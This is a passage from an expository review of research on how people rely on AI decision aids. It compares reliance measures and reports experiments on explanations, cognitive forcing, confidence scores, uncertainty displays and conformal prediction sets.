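In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own first. Answering first brought people's overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it.

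The benchmark in these reanalyses is meant to be an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the AI is right in situations like the current one. But when each case is a different text, no situation repeats, and the researchers' main calculation treats the recorded outcome as if it had been predictable. This sets the benchmark too high and may exaggerate discrimination loss. The researchers repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, a more conservative method, and reached the same conclusions.

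The framework also assumes a choice between two recommendations, so it does not fit a task such as pricing a house, where a person may settle on a figure between their own and the AI's. Discrimination loss may arise because people misjudge the AI's chance of being right or because they misjudge their own, and these causes call for different remedies.

### A field without an agreed measure

Guo and colleagues' approach has not replaced the others. In their 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in use. Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, based only on whether people's final answers follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The other two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or harmful.

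Researchers use different terms for the same behavior. When a person replaces a wrong answer with correct AI advice, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, and Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance. In the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance", although most other researchers use "over-reliance" only for a mistake.

The resulting rates can differ just as much. The physician who made 820 right decisions agreed with wrong advice 108 times, including 66 cases in which she had made the same mistake herself. The traditional view would divide those 108 cases by all 220 in which she received wrong advice, for an over-reliance rate of 49%. Schemmer and colleagues' approach counts only the 42 right answers she gave up, out of 154, which gives 27%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same 42 cases by all 388 disagreements, which gives 11%. Readers comparing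 over-reliance rates across studies therefore need to check what each one was divided by.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, also found no definitive, objective measure of trust calibration, and proposed one. Their measure is the total reward a team could have earned with the best possible decisions, minus what it did earn. If each right decision is worth one point, the same physician falls short by 180 points. Under Guo and colleagues' framework, her loss is zero, because nobody with her information could have done better. Henrique and Santos's measure is useful for estimating the room for improvement, but it counts bad luck as misplaced trust.

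Raees and Papangelis found other gaps. Researchers have paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance and mostly study isolated decisions, although reliance may change as people gain experience with a system. Nearly all the measures also need a known right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks.

### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

Some critics question the whole approach of calibrating trust, because a user can be right to believe a tool and still come to harm by following its advice. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm on the way. A decision-support tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and the hiker takes it. But the left path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a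 head injury. A study of trust calibration would find nothing wrong, because the hiker believed a tool that was right about the distance.

Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" problems, where some are unknown or unknowable. They argue that trust calibration suits only small-world problems. It requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, and that standard must stay fixed, whereas an AI system may change what its users want. Trust calibration also reduces the decision to accepting or rejecting a recommendation, when the hard part may be working out the options. A hiker in fog, for example, could also wait for it to clear, turn back, or ask someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help people with earlier steps, such as setting goals and choosing a strategy.

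They argue that a better mathematical basis for trust calibration, such as Guo and colleagues' framework, would not be enough, because the framework works only once someone has settled the decision problem, including what each outcome is worth. This describes the framework's assumptions fairly. Guo and colleagues could include the risk of a head injury in the payoff, but only if somebody had thought of it and could estimate how likely it was on each path.

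A better reply uses Lee and See's idea of specificity. The tool identified the shorter path, and the hiker treated it as the best path. Trust with high functional specificity would have covered only the tool's distances. A hiker who considered shelter, the storm and the option of turning back would still need to know whether those distances were reliable. Calibrated trust in a prediction is therefore still useful in a large-world decision, though it is only one part of deciding well. Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is valuable for well-defined problems, but object to its use as a general-purpose standard.

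Their objection is strongest where there is no prediction to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer against which to calibrate trust in advice. Hospital triage is also less clear-cut than the worked examples suggest. If a patient is admitted and recovers, the hospital never finds out what would have happened at home, so someone has to judge whether she needed the bed. The calibration errors, Brier scores and reliance measures for a real triage aid would all depend on that judgement.

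## Whether explanations help people judge when to rely on AI

The usual argument for explanations is that they help users tell good advice from bad. For example, if a triage aid recommends sending a patient home and gives a normal oxygen reading as its main reason, a physician who sees the patient struggling to breathe might overrule it. For this to work in general, explanations of wrong advice must look wrong, and users must examine them, recognise the fault and reject the advice. If any of these conditions fails, the explanation may not help, or may make wrong advice more convincing.

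### Visual puzzles and law questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. Their 27 participants, all master's students in scientific and technical subjects, solved up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a grid from eight options. For each puzzle, they gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or a few lines of prose from a language model.

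| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. The 49.8% figure suggests severe under-reliance only if the AI was right about 76% of the time, as the researchers had told participants. The 76% was a rough summary of two systems' past results, 87.9% for one and 10 out of 16 for the other. In the 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, the reported percentages imply that the AI was right only 108 times. When the AI was wrong in these cases, participants' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. With 27 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

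A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups and gave them ten hard puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI that was right on six of the puzzles. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, while the group without help scored 24.6%. Adding prose, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

The third experiment had a different result. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had ChatGPT-5's answers to help them, and six of those were again correct.

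| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped students judge when to rely on the advice. Students followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice, but they still failed to correct over half of the AI's errors. Each group had only 20 students, and everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so the size of the benefit may partly depend on those four questions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems, whereas people solving a visual puzzle have to translate the words back into shapes. But the experiments also used different AI models, so they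 can't show whether the type of problem caused the difference in results.

The type of explanation and the person reading it may matter too. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 participants judged loan applications or screened job candidates. All saw the AI's advice and its confidence. Some also saw a local explanation, which showed how much each fact about the applicant had counted, and others saw a "model-centric" one, such as a rule or a summary of the model's general behaviour. When the AI was right, the odds of a right decision were about 46% higher with local explanations than with model-centric ones.

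When the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, the effect depended on participants' "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard. Local explanations reduced over-reliance among people with low scores but increased it among people with high scores, even though high scorers might have been expected to read more critically. This result comes from only 133 decisions. The analysis also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either type was better than none. In the loan task, the "model-centric" explanations were rules generated for one case at a time, which makes the comparison between local and global explanations less clear-cut.

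### When wrong advice comes with a good explanation

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved accuracy mostly in studies where the AI was far better than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%, so participants could have scored higher simply by following the AI more often.

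Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered LSAT questions. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with confidence alone and 88% when LIME's highlights for the predicted answer were added. In the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with almost no net effect.

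On book reviews, explanations instead raised participants' accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those cases right, so participants may have seen enough obvious mistakes to become wary of the AI.

For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone throughout, so that the arguments for wrong advice would sound as good as those for right advice. Highlighting can also mislead, even without a written argument. One book review opened with praise and ended with criticism, and the AI wrongly classified it as positive. Highlighting the opening sentence would correctly show what favoured that answer, but a hurried reader might not read as far as the criticism.

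Explanations of predictions about people have a similar weakness. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 participants to predict either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third worked alone, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and an "anchor", a rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the prediction regardless of the others. Each participant judged 50 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

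The AI's predictions made participants more accurate on income but not on reoffending, and adding rules to explain them made no significant difference to either. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to doubt the AI, but the rules did not improve that sense. Only 14 of the 200 participants with AI help were more accurate than the AI on their own set of cases, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations.

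Alufaisan and colleagues note that the studies that found a benefit from explanations had used photographs of food and the text of hotel reviews, while those that found none had used records about people or property. A photograph or a text at least contains the answer, but a defendant's record doesn't show whether he will reoffend. A rule for predicting that someone won't reoffend, such as "over 45 with no prior arrests", looks just as sensible for the few people who fit it and reoffend anyway.

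### Few users check, and some look for the wrong signs

Many people seldom use explanations to check advice. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, among participants who mentioned using the explanations, only 17% for the reviews and 2% for the LSAT said they had used them to validate the AI's answer. Others used the highlights to skim the reviews faster. Alufaisan and colleagues found that adding a rule to the AI's prediction did not meaningfully increase the time people took to answer, though short rules may not take long to read.

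Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which participants could detect the AI's errors themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, giving the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. In a quarter of the photographs, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph.

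On those photographs, people working without the AI were right 49% of the time about which ingredient to remove. Those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation from the start were right 8% of the time, and 64% of their choices matched the AI's mistake. Many of them could presumably have chosen correctly without the AI, so lack of knowledge does not explain the drop.

People who do read explanations may also judge them by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. Each team gave its own answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two agents, and then settled on a final answer. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best signs that an answer was right. Players were more likely to choose explanations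 that contained quotations or shared words with the question. Use of specific evidence from the question was the only leading feature that predicted both right answers and players' choices.

These are correlations. The players could also catch an obvious mistake. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The team kept its own correct answer, nitrogen, which the other agent supported. But when players revised their answers, they cited an explanation as the reason in only 4.4% of cases, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the agents.

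People can also recognise a weak explanation without knowing a better answer. Bansal and colleagues showed participants arguments for each of the AI's top two answers whenever its confidence was low. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that some participants became suspicious of the AI but still couldn't solve the problem themselves.

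### Models that people can read

All these experiments used explanations of individual outputs. An interpretable model instead lets users see the calculation itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested whether this helps, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. All participants saw the same facts about the apartments, and the two-fact and eight-fact models made nearly the same predictions.

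In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed their model no more closely than participants who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions followed theirs. For ordinary apartments, participants in every group would on average have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction without adjusting it.

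The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights had the information needed to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

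In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they were introduced to the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's figure:

weight of advice = | final estimate − first estimate | / | model's prediction − first estimate |

For example, someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Participants gave similar weight to the readable model that used two facts and the opaque model that used eight. This time, seeing the model's weights did not make people worse at correcting the unusual price.

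Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that estimating the price first had made them look at it. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't told, those who saw the weights again corrected the price less than those who didn't, but this difference essentially disappeared among participants who were told. The experiment used only the two-fact model, so even a very simple formula can draw attention away from the case.

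The participants were lay people, and a physician who uses the same points score every day may not be distracted by it. The readable model also helped the researchers design the test. They could see from its large weight for bathrooms which kind of apartment would expose its errors.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Checking advice takes effort, and people may reasonably skip it when it brings them little. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice of this kind, in which people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task. In simplified form, a check is worth making if

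chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check leads to the right answer × value of the right answer > cost of checking

Suppose a person earns ten cents for each right answer and the AI's advice is wrong one time in five. Checking the advice is worth two cents of effort per answer if it corrects every error, but only 0.2 cents if it corrects one error in ten.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. In some conditions, the software also highlighted the AI's route. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route visibly went through a wall.

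In the first study, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares). On large ones (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance, and participants' accuracy rose. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a route through it, but in a large maze checking is much less work than solving. Later studies found less over-reliance when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a highlighted line instead of written directions ("left, up, right, up"), and when participants were paid more for right answers.

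Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let users verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard computational puzzle, which may take a very long time to find but little time to check. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five results where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 results, and in those three it also happened without explanations. Five results are not many, and Fok and Weld decided what counted as verification after the results were public.

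Even so, their list suggests that the part of the original argument that fails most often is the assumption that wrong advice will come with a visibly wrong explanation, since 24 of the 29 results involved explanations that did not let users verify the answer. It is also easier to understand why people don't examine explanations if reading them carefully seldom exposes an error. That doesn't excuse the mistakes with the photographs of meals, where looking at the plate could have been enough to catch the error.

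Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation's fidelity to the model matters for debugging but is largely irrelevant to the quality of decisions. For example, an unbroken route through a maze proves that the exit can be reached, however the AI found the route.

People can often verify only part of what an AI tells them. A physician, for example, may be able to check the oxygen reading that an aid cites but not the advice itself. Finding an error may also leave the user without the right answer, since seeing that a suggested maze route passes through a wall does not reveal the correct exit. Whether people can verify an AI's answer may depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task. Fok and Weld classed the LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study as ones that did not allow verification, but students in Cohen and colleagues' study benefited from a language model's explanations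 of the same type of question.

### Making people think first

Designers can also push users to think about a case before they accept the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, on the meal photographs. Some participants had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

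| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient to remove | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | – |

The forcing designs prevented some over-reliance, but on the photographs the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people without the AI. Across all the photographs, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the photographs, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People seem to have caught more of the AI's errors, but also to have relied on it less in general. Every forcing design also included the explanation, so it is unclear from the experiment whether participants read it more carefully or gave more weight to their own first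 thoughts.

Participants who trusted a design more, or said they would like to use it frequently, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer might therefore pick one that leaves them more exposed to its mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also studied need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard), as Cau and Spano later did. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully right answers (both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. The rise among the others, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for those high in the trait and from 9% to 26% for the others. Since Cau and Spano found that local explanations misled people high in the trait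 more, there is little basis yet for choosing explanations according to a user's personality.

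## How showing confidence changes reliance

To catch wrong advice by reading an explanation, a user has to find the fault in it. A confidence score could help her even when she can't find one, because she would know which advice is more likely to be wrong. The argument for showing confidence has three premises:

1. People follow the AI more when its stated confidence is high and less when it is low.
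2. The stated confidence is accurate.
3. People do better than the AI on the cases where it is unsure.

In a hypothetical example, a physician who used an aid's confidence scores made 820 correct decisions for 1,000 patients, 40 more than if she had always followed the aid. She would have lost that gain if she had ignored the scores, if advice marked 90% had been right only 65% of the time, or if she had been only as accurate as the aid on patients marked 60%.

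Researchers can study how people respond to an AI's stated confidence without settling the other two premises. They show accurate confidence scores to some participants but not to others, and compare when each group follows the AI's advice.

### An icing aid for pilots

In an early aviation study, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. Slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, describe this as a "confidence trend display", which showed the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

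The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. An overall reliability figure could not have helped them in the same way, because it stays the same whether the aid is nearly certain or close to guessing.

The participants were experienced pilots doing something close to their real job, which is rare in this field. But a pilot can soon see whether a response to ice is working and change it, whereas a physician who sends a patient home may not learn for days that the advice was wrong.

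### Confidence scores for income predictions

Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary confidence score. They asked 72 crowd workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Each fact came with the number of people out of ten with that characteristic who earned that much, such as five out of ten executives and managers. These figures gave the workers some of the background knowledge an expert would have. Working alone, they were right 65% of the time, while the AI was right on 75% of the same cases.

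Half of the participants saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Inaccurate scores cause other problems.

Participants who saw no score switched to the AI's answer at about the same rate whether its confidence was low or high, so they apparently couldn't tell which predictions were doubtful. Showing the score made people switch much more often when confidence was above 80%, made little difference between 60% and 80%, and seemed to make them slightly less willing to switch below 60%. This change in how switching varied with confidence was statistically clear (F(4,256) = 15.8, where a value near 1 would be expected if the score had no such effect).

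The confidence score therefore mainly made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice. It did less to make them wary of low-confidence advice, and it made them switch more often overall.

In a stricter test, half of the participants had to decide whether to hand the case over to the AI without ever seeing its prediction. The AI's stated confidence affected their choices in much the same way, so people must have responded to the number itself and not just to whether the AI's answer looked plausible.

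Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that their version of the model made predictions without the person's marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. These participants relied on the model as much as the others. That was reasonable, because leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83% on ordinary test data.

After every case, including 20 practice cases, participants learned whether they and the model had been right. This gave them a good opportunity, which users of real decision support often lack, to discover that "nine times out of ten" was true. Even so, their final answers were no more accurate with the confidence score than without it, possibly because the same cases were hard for both people and the model.

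### Confidence compared with explanations

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a Shapley explanation. This was a chart with a bar for each fact in the profile, orange if the fact made a high income more likely and blue if it made one less likely. Longer bars marked facts that contributed more. Nine new participants saw these charts, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen confidence scores and one that had seen only predictions.

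Participants who saw explanations switched at about the same rate at every level of confidence, as did those who saw only predictions (p = 0.66 for the difference in overall switching). The explanation group switched significantly less often than those who saw confidence scores. Its final accuracy was no better than that of the other groups, and if anything slightly worse.

With only nine people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from explanations. The researchers also recruited these nine separately rather than randomly assigning people to the three displays, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

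Participants could have worked out the model's confidence from the chart, because the model is unsure when the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning didn't think of this and only checked whether the longest bars made sense. In two of the study's low-confidence examples, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income, which looks sensible however sure the model is. Some participants may also have found the chart overwhelming or ignored it.

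### Showing confidence and explanations together

Designers do not have to choose between the two. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, gave 112 participants a version of the same income task, with the threshold raised to $100,000 to allow for inflation. Each participant saw one of four displays:

- the model's prediction
- the prediction and its confidence
- the prediction, its confidence, and the model's "recall" for each income group
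- all of the above, plus Shapley explanations of the prediction and of the model as a whole

Recall is the share of a group, such as actual high earners, that the model correctly identifies. After each of 16 decisions, participants rated how much they had relied on the model.

Among people who saw only the prediction and its confidence score, reported reliance was 9.8% higher when the model was confident than when it wasn't. In the other three groups, reported reliance hardly varied with the model's confidence. This is unsurprising for the group that saw only predictions, but the other two groups also saw the same confidence score.

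The effect disappeared even in the group that saw recall but no explanations, so explanations can't be the only reason. People may give each number less weight when there are several. Recall is also easy to misread. A participant who saw that a model identifies half of all high earners might have wrongly concluded that its predictions of high earnings are right half the time, and so dismissed a confidence score of 80%.

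The participants' own confidence had a larger effect on reliance than the model's. Across all four displays, they reported relying on the model 7.8% less when they were sure of their own answer, while the model's confidence changed reported reliance by only 2.4%. A physician with a firm opinion may therefore give little weight to the model's confidence score.

Explanations improved people's understanding of the model, as measured by nine questions. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the people shown explanations had to pass a short quiz on reading the charts before taking part. The reliance ratings are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than switching.

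### Why the AI is unsure

An aid's prediction may be uncertain because outcomes vary among similar patients (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the aid has data on too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty). Holstein and colleagues examined whether people respond differently to the two. In two experiments with 80 participants each, people estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person's estimate moved towards the middle of the range.

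In the first experiment, the AI's stated uncertainty varied from 3% to 90%. At 3%, for example, the range for a $100,000 house ran from $97,000 to $103,000. Half the participants learned that the uncertainty came from variation in prices, and the other half learned that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. They had to pass a quiz on the meaning of the term before continuing. Both groups relied less on the AI as its uncertainty rose. The decline was somewhat steeper for the group told about gaps in knowledge, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

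The second experiment compared people who saw only the range with people who also saw separate labels for the two kinds of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". People who saw the labels moved an average of 88% of the way to the AI's figure when both kinds were very low. When both were very high, the average was 18% and the median was zero. The two kinds had similar effects at every level. The labels made no significant difference to average reliance, although an exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected advice outright more often when a label showed high uncertainty.

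People responded strongly to the amount of uncertainty but hardly at all to its source. If a hospital wants physicians to use their own experience when a kind of patient is new to the aid, it probably needs to tell them so plainly rather than expect them to infer it from a technical label. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on the AI at the right times. In the first experiment, though, they placed the middle of the range further from the true price when the stated uncertainty was higher, so it made sense for people to move less towards it.

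Wide ranges also had a side effect, because participants whose first estimate already fell inside the AI's range moved much less towards its middle. Someone who guesses $280,000 and then sees a range of $150,000 to $450,000 may feel that the AI has confirmed her guess, though the range would have included almost any reasonable guess. A vague prediction can therefore reassure people about their own opinion when it should make them less sure of the answer.

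Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, compared errors on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Their 130 participants checked a model that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Each screen showed 15 photographs for 18 seconds. The model mislabelled five of them, and a yellow border marked those labels as low-confidence. The mislabelled animals were cats and dogs for one group and, for the other, small mammals such as squirrels that the model had never learned to classify.

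The groups did not differ significantly in their stated willingness to rely on the model. Those who saw errors on unfamiliar animals felt they better understood how the model worked and why it was uncertain. They corrected labels faster but corrected fewer of the errors. The photographs differed between the groups, which may account for some of these differences.

### How much detail to show

Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, studied 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students, a more relevant group than most researchers use. Participants received diagnostic recommendations with no, some or a lot of information about uncertainty. Both moderate and high detail improved participants' cognitive load (the mental effort involved) and gave them a more accurate mental picture of the AI. These two improvements statistically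 explained part of the effect on appropriate reliance.

Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate level of detail about uncertainty is best, partly because a high level did not make the AI seem more transparent. But perceived transparency did not explain the effect on reliance, so this is a weak reason to leave information out. The results give stronger support for telling clinicians about uncertainty than for any particular level of detail.

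More detail about a model's confidence can help when there are many possible answers. Subramanian et al. (2023), in *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge*, asked people to identify plants and animals with help from an image-recognition model. Some also saw the model's probability for every possible label, as numbers and in visual form. The recommendations alone made people more accurate and more confident. Adding the probabilities increased accuracy further without increasing confidence, which suggests such a display might limit the overconfidence that AI advice can cause. Participants who knew more about the subject were less confident when they saw the probabilities, which the researchers considered appropriate.

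In Zhang and colleagues' income task, a full list of probabilities would have added nothing to a single confidence score, because there were only two possible answers. When a model identifies a bird from among many species, the list also shows how probable the other species are. A birdwatcher who knows that the top-ranked species doesn't live in the region can look at the second.

### Prediction sets

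A long list of probabilities takes time to read, and the probabilities may not be calibrated. A system can instead show a short list of plausible answers. *Conformal prediction* builds such lists so that they include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 80% or 90%. It works with any classifier, even a black box. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, which uses past cases that the developers kept out of training.

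Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four skin conditions, and the developers have held back nine patients whose diagnoses they know. They look up the probability that the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis:

95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%

They subtract each of these from 100 to get an error score, which is high when the model gave the truth a low probability:

5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 70, 90

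With *n* held-out cases and an acceptable miss rate of *α*, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

For a miss rate of 20%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 70. The set for a new patient therefore includes every condition with a score of 70 or less, that is, a probability of at least 30%. For a miss rate of 10%, *k* is 9 and the cut-off is 90, so the set includes every condition with a probability of at least 10%.

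| Patient | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Melanoma | 80% set | 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 12% | 4% | 1% | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis |
| B | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% | Eczema, psoriasis | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm |
| C | 3% | 70% | 2% | 25% | Psoriasis | Psoriasis, melanoma |
| D | 28% | 27% | 25% | 20% | None | All four |

The method works because a new patient from the same population as the nine old ones has a score that is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. The 80% set misses the right diagnosis only if the score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though the sets then become larger or less useful. With only nine held-out patients, the method could achieve a 5% miss rate only by listing every condition every time.

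The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could appear in any order without changing the statistics. This condition would fail if a hospital started seeing a different mix of patients. Even when the condition is met, the guarantee holds only on average, over many patients and many possible samples of held-out cases. With equal numbers of adults and children, an 80% rate could mean 95% for adults and 65% for children. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly call these sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Some versions give separate guarantees for chosen groups, but they need more data.

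Another limitation is that the cut-off depends on error rates and ignores how serious each mistake would be. Patient C's 80% set leaves out melanoma, though the model gives it a 25% chance, and a doctor would want to rule out a dangerous cancer at a much lower probability than that. A set also doesn't show which of its members is most likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability is easier to use, because a decision-maker can weigh it against the consequences of each mistake, whereas there is no single best way to choose from a set. Patient D's set is empty because of the simple score used here. With more elaborate scores, the size of the set is a better guide to how hard the case is.

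*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants named objects photographed from odd angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told participants the rate.

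| Task | Possible labels | Stated rate of including the right answer | Average size of conformal set | Answers chosen from conformal set | Answers chosen from fixed set of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 94% | 1.68 | 95% | 97% |
| Emotions | 10 | 92% | 2.49 | 92% | 94% |
| Names | 10 | 98% | 1.82 | 99% | 99% |

People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given fixed sets in all three tasks (59.1% versus 55.4% in the emotion task). They were not consistently faster, perhaps because reading a set also takes time.

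Cresswell and colleagues note that people chose from the conformal sets about as often as the sets contained the right answer. They suggest that the varying set sizes may help people see when to trust a set. But the matching rates do not show this, because a person could choose an answer outside the set 8% of the time and still do so in the wrong cases.

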